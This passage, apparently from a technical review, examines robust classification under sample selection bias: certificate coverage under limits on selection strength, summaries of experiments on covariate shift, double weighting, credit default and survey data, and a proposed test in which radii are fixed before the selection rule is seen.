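Which methods can work depends on the rule used to select the skewed sample. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* (Du and Wu, 2021) distinguishes selection that is completely random, selection that depends on the inputs, selection that depends on the label, and selection that may depend on both. A test of protection against more than covariate shift needs a selection rule that depends on the label.

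In the running example, an experimenter can start with a population like $Q_A$ or $Q_B$ and produce the skewed training distribution $P$ by keeping each person with the following probability.

| Cell | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| $x=1,\ y=1$ | 78% | 84% |
| $x=1,\ y=0$ | 37.5% | 55% |
| $x=0,\ y=1$ | 37.5% | 16% |
| $x=0,\ y=0$ | 60% | 94% |

Suppose the analyst knows only that $f=0.6$ and tries several limits on the data defect correlation $\rho$. For each limit on $\rho$, the quadratic formula given earlier gives a range for every cell, and the analyst also applies the limits that follow from $f$. The results for a large sample are as follows.

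| Limit on $\lvert\rho\rvert$ | Certificate | Holds in case A (error 22.4%)? | Holds in case B (error 42.4%)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0% | No | No |
| 0.1 | 18.6% | No | No |
| 0.25 | 28.0% | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 47.3% | Yes | Yes |
| 0.75 | 48.4% | Yes | Yes |

The certificate at 0.25 is 28.0% here, compared with 26.5% before, because the earlier radii used standard deviations from $Q_A$, which an analyst would not have in practice. At 0.5, the certificate holds in case B even though $Q_B$ is outside the set, so a test should report separately whether the set contains the target distribution and whether the certificate holds.

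The robust method, ERM and importance weighting all choose "predict $x$" in every row. In case B, training on a random sample would give "call everyone ill" instead, so a larger radius corrects the certificate but doesn't improve the classifier.

An experimenter who instead calculated the radii from the selection rule would get the separate radii that just cover $Q_B$. Those radii would produce the coin rule, which beats ERM by three points. That improvement would come from information no analyst has, so it's best if the person who sets the radii hasn't seen the selection rule.

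Repeated draws under one rule measure only sampling error. With 1,000 training cases and a limit of 0.25, the certificate varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so it holds in nearly every draw in case A and in almost none in case B. The experimenter has to vary the rule to learn how often a limit on selection bias is good enough. Even if a certificate holds in all of 100 independent draws, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence.

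### Moment-based classifiers under covariate shift

Liu and Ziebart tested their robust bias-aware classifier on four public datasets covering mushrooms, cars, tic-tac-toe positions and nursery-school applications. To create skewed training samples, they selected cases at random, with probabilities that depended on each case's inputs but not its label. They averaged the results over 50 such samples per dataset and compared the classifier with ordinary logistic regression and an importance-weighted version.

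The measure was the logarithmic loss with base 2, which is 1 for a classifier that gives both labels a probability of 50%. The robust classifier had a loss below 1 on all four datasets. The other two had losses significantly above 1 on three of them, even with heavy regularization. They beat the robust classifier on the nursery data, where the patterns they learned from the skewed sample also held in the target population.

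This is good evidence that the robust classifier avoids overconfidence, but weaker evidence about its error rate. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen label a probability of 99% has a loss of 1.34, which is worse than a coin flip's loss even though the classifier makes far fewer errors. Liu and Ziebart also built their density estimates partly from the selection rule, which an analyst would not know.

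Kouw and Loog (2017), in *Target contrastive pessimistic risk for robust domain adaptation*, got a much worse result for the same classifier. They used seven public datasets and treated each full dataset as the target population. Within each class, they started from the case nearest the origin and drew others with a probability that fell quickly with distance. They drew 50 training cases in total and kept the classes in their original proportions. Because each class had its own starting point, cases with the same inputs but different labels could have different chances of being selected.

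The robust bias-aware classifier had a mean AUC of 0.579, the lowest of the seven methods compared. The others ranged from 0.675 to 0.698. On a diabetes dataset its AUC was 0.271, so reversing its ranking of the patients would have given 0.729.

Kouw and Loog attribute this to a mismatch between the moments of the sample and those of the target population, since their selection rule always reduces the variance. But Liu and Ziebart's basic method constrains only the moments of the training distribution, without assuming that they match the target's. The implementation may be partly responsible, because Kouw and Loog used only first-order features and estimated the density ratio by fitting normal distributions, an estimate that can be badly wrong with 50 cases and dozens of variables. The two studies also used different measures. AUC depends on how a classifier ranks cases, and multiplying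 the scores by a poor density ratio can scramble the ranking.

Kouw and Loog compared a robust method with training on the full population, but the method was their own and uses no moment constraints. It looks for the classifier with the largest guaranteed improvement over the ordinary one, whatever the labels of the unlabelled target cases. They compared its squared error with that of a linear classifier trained in the ordinary way on the skewed sample and one trained on all the target cases with their true labels. Their method closed 97% of the gap between those two on a radar dataset, 59% on the car data, 16% on the diabetes data and none of it on tic-tac-toe. Even a cautious method can therefore remove most of the extra error caused by the skew, but the amount varies widely between datasets.

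Another test used heart disease records from Ohio, California, Hungary and Switzerland, with the methods trained on one location and tested on another. The differences between locations were already in the data. Heart disease was present in 46% of the Ohio patients and 93% of the Swiss patients, and some locations rarely recorded measurements that others used routinely. The robust bias-aware classifier, importance weighting and two other adaptive methods often had an AUC below 0.5. Differences this large violate the covariate shift assumption, and they affect which measurements were recorded as well as which patients were sampled.

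### Tests of double weighting

Segovia-Martín and colleagues first tested their double-weighted classifier on simulated data with two clusters of cases. Importance weighting did poorly when 95% of the training cases came from one cluster and the target population was roughly balanced, a setting that resembles a skewed sample. The robust bias-aware classifier did poorly in the opposite setting, where the training sample was roughly balanced and 95% of the target cases came from one cluster. The double-weighted classifier handled both settings.

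They then created 16 shifts in four public datasets. They drew cases above the median of a feature (or of the first principal component, a weighted sum of all the features) with probability 0.7 for training and 0.3 for testing. If cases below the median were drawn with the remaining probability, no input was more than about 2.3 times as common in testing as in training, a moderate shift. Five more tests used internet newsgroup messages, with training and test messages from different periods.

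With the 0-1 loss, the robust classifier had the lowest error or tied for it in 17 of the 21 tests. The table shows some of the errors, averaged over 100 random splits. Kernel mean matching, the competing method most similar in design, weights only the training cases.

| Test | Importance weighting | Robust bias-aware | Kernel mean matching | Double weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation, first feature | 55% | 34% | 32% | 30% |
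| Breast cancer, first feature | 5% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| Haberman (cancer survival), third feature | 33% | 36% | 42% | 35% |
| Ringnorm (simulated), first component | 32% | 26% | 28% | 27% |
| Newsgroups, computing or science | 41% | 42% | 40% | 22% |
| Newsgroups, computing or talk | 37% | 40% | 34% | 11% |

The gains on the newsgroup data are large, and the time shift in those data is real. The blood donation result is less impressive than it looks. About 76% of the cases in the full dataset belong to one class, so always choosing that class would be wrong on only about 24% of them. The skewed test sets may contain a different mix of classes, but a comparison with this simple rule would have been useful. The main table for real data also omits unweighted ERM, which appears in the simulations.

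The tests also provide little evidence about certificates, because the method does not set its radii to achieve coverage. However, using the minimax risk to choose the cap on the weights worked well, giving errors close to those of the best cap.

### Credit default with the radii fixed in advance

In the 2026 experiment by Şen and colleagues, each simulation drew a random set of records from a dataset of 30,000 credit card clients, kept the records hidden, and released only noisy moments and a noisy histogram. The experimenters knew the distribution of the noise, so before training they could choose radii that gave each ambiguity set a 95% chance of containing the hidden data's distribution. The probability that both sets contain it is therefore at least 90%.

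They trained a neural network to predict default, using the moment set alone, the total variation set alone, or both. The benchmark was the same network trained on the hidden records. The table shows how much each version's average logarithmic loss on new clients exceeded the benchmark's.

| Hidden records | Moment set | Total variation set | Both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45% | 57% | 38% |
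| 6,000 | 32% | 35% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| 14,000 | 25% | 10% | 7% |
| 18,000 | 24% | 8% | 6% |

With both sets and enough records, the network performed almost as well as one trained on the full data, even though it was not trained on any individual records. The true gap may be slightly smaller, because the benchmark used the test data to decide when to stop training.

However, the hidden records were a random sample, and no group was missing from them. The experiment tests protection against noisy summaries, and the noise matters less as the number of records grows. A radius that also allowed for selection bias would stop shrinking at some point, and the excess loss would probably level off.

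### Tests of selection bounds

Two experiments by Sahoo and colleagues are closer to the selection problem, but they give only indirect evidence for the moment-based method because they test bounds on $\Gamma$, the strength of selection, rather than moment sets.

In the first, the task was to predict how many days each of 19,571 patients would spend in intensive care, using 20 facts recorded in the first 24 hours. One rule made a patient's chance of selection proportional to how common their length of stay was. If two-day stays were twice as common as ten-day stays in the population, they became four times as common in the sample. A second rule made the chance inversely proportional to the square of that frequency, so in the same example ten-day stays became twice as common as two-day stays.

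Both rules select directly on the outcome. As the analyst raised $\Gamma$ from 2 to 16, the conditional method's squared error rose on data resembling the skewed sample and fell on the original patients. The unconditional method's error changed much less. Sahoo and colleagues suspect that this method concentrated on cases that no model could predict well, as it did in their simulation.

The second experiment used a real difference between two surveys from 2021. The Household Pulse Survey, conducted online, had more than 1.1 million responses and a response rate between 2% and 10%. The Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, conducted by telephone, had about 424,000 responses and a response rate of 44%. The researchers trained models on the online survey to predict a score for anxiety and depression from age, income, education and other characteristics, then tested them on the telephone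 survey.

Raising $\Gamma$ at first reduced the loss on the telephone survey and increased it on the online survey, but beyond a certain point the telephone loss rose again. The conditional method with importance weights beat the unconditional one at every value of $\Gamma$ tested, with both linear models and neural networks. An ordinary model based on decision trees did no better than the ordinary linear and neural models, so switching to another flexible method was not enough.

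This is the most realistic favourable test, because no experimenter wrote the selection rule. But identifying the best value of $\Gamma$ required the telephone survey's outcomes, and an analyst who had those could train on them directly. The telephone survey is also an imperfect target, because more than half of the people contacted did not respond and it did not ask the questions behind the score. The researchers estimated the scores with a formula based on an earlier survey, so part of the difference between the surveys may come from how the scores were measured. As with the Epic sepsis model, a change in what the label means can be mistaken for a change in population.

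### When robust training does not help

The results are much less encouraging when the aim is to improve predictions for particular groups of patients. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) covered five prediction tasks in three hospital databases, the largest with 212,140 patients. The outcomes were death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days. The study grouped patients by age, by sex, or by race and ethnicity.

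Pfohl and colleagues compared ERM on all the data with separate models for each group, samples balanced between groups, model selection by worst-group performance, and several forms of group robust training. With few exceptions, none of the alternatives did better than ERM for every group. For predicting death in hospital, robust training over age groups slightly improved calibration for patients aged 75 to 90 but made predictions worse for younger groups. They conclude that better predictions for a group may require more data about it, or less noisy data.

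The training and test sets drew patients from the same databases, and both included every group, so the study doesn't test whether robust training protects against people missing from the sample. It shows that robust training helps little when the ordinary model already fits each group about as well as the data allow, which matches the theory for well-specified models.

The choice of groups can also decide the outcome. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) deliberately skewed four datasets of images and text. In the chest X-ray training data, for example, they linked the label, fluid around the lungs, to whether the patient had a pacemaker. This pattern held for 95% of training patients of one sex and 80% of the other. The test images had no such link.

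They trained models with up to 15 different groupings, using group robust training, resampling and two other methods. Across the datasets, the choice of groups could raise the AUC by more than 0.07 compared with ERM or lower it by as much as 0.08. Groups that combined the label with the misleading attribute, such as the pacemaker, generally helped. Groups based on the second attribute, such as sex, tended to worsen results, even when the ERM model was noticeably less accurate for one of those groups. Random groups usually did harm too.

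Alloula and colleagues explain the pattern by how close reweighting the groups can bring the training distribution to the test distribution. This closeness correlated strongly with performance (coefficients between 0.73 and 0.97), but they could calculate it only because they had designed the shift. By the same reasoning, a moment constraint helps if it describes what the selection changed, which an accuracy gap between two groups does not reveal.

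### What artificial skew can show

A test with a known selection rule can prove that a method fails. If the certificate is too low even though the target population is in the ambiguity set, there is a mistake in the theory, the solver or the allowance for sampling error. The test can also measure how quickly the error grows as selection becomes stronger than the analyst's limit, and how much an unnecessarily large radius reduces accuracy.

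Testing on deliberately skewed data can't show that a limit on $\rho$ or $\Gamma$ is realistic. The experimenter chooses the selection rule and its strength, so a method can look good simply because the rule matches its assumptions. Covariate shift methods tend to do well when selection depends on the inputs, and a $\Gamma$ bound suits a rule that keeps selection probabilities within a fixed factor. Rules that violate a method's assumptions are more informative about how it will behave in practice.

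Such a test can't include people who are missing from the original dataset. Hospital records used to represent the full population, for instance, leave out people who avoid hospitals. An experimenter can remove some of the recorded patients, but the people who never came may differ from them in other ways. Using a pair of real datasets, such as an online survey and a more complete survey of the same population, avoids part of this problem. But the experimenter then doesn't know the selection rule, so it is harder to find out why a certificate failed.

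### Comparisons that are missing

The main comparisons in these studies leave a gap where an analyst most needs evidence.

| Study | What selection depends on | How the radius or bound was set | Comparison with full-data training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Ziebart | Inputs | Sampling error | No |
| Kouw and Loog | Inputs and, indirectly, the label | Cross-validation on the skewed sample | Only for their own method, which is not moment-based |
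| Segovia-Martín and colleagues | Inputs, or time | Smallest radii that leave the set non-empty | No |
| Şen and colleagues | No selection bias | Known noise, fixed in advance | Yes |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Outcome, or unknown | Several values of $\Gamma$ | No |

None of these studies compares a moment-based classifier, with a radius for selection bias fixed in advance, to one trained on the full population. Nor do they measure how often a moment-based certificate holds when selection depends on the label. The success of the credit default experiment doesn't provide this evidence, because its radii could be calculated from known noise.

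The missing experiment could be run with existing theory and ordinary data. One team could take a public health dataset, choose several selection rules that depend on both inputs and outcome, and describe how each sample was recruited. A second team would see only each sample and its description, and commit to a limit on $\rho$, or on each cell's chance of selection, before training. The share of rules for which the certificate held would then measure both the method and the second team's judgement.
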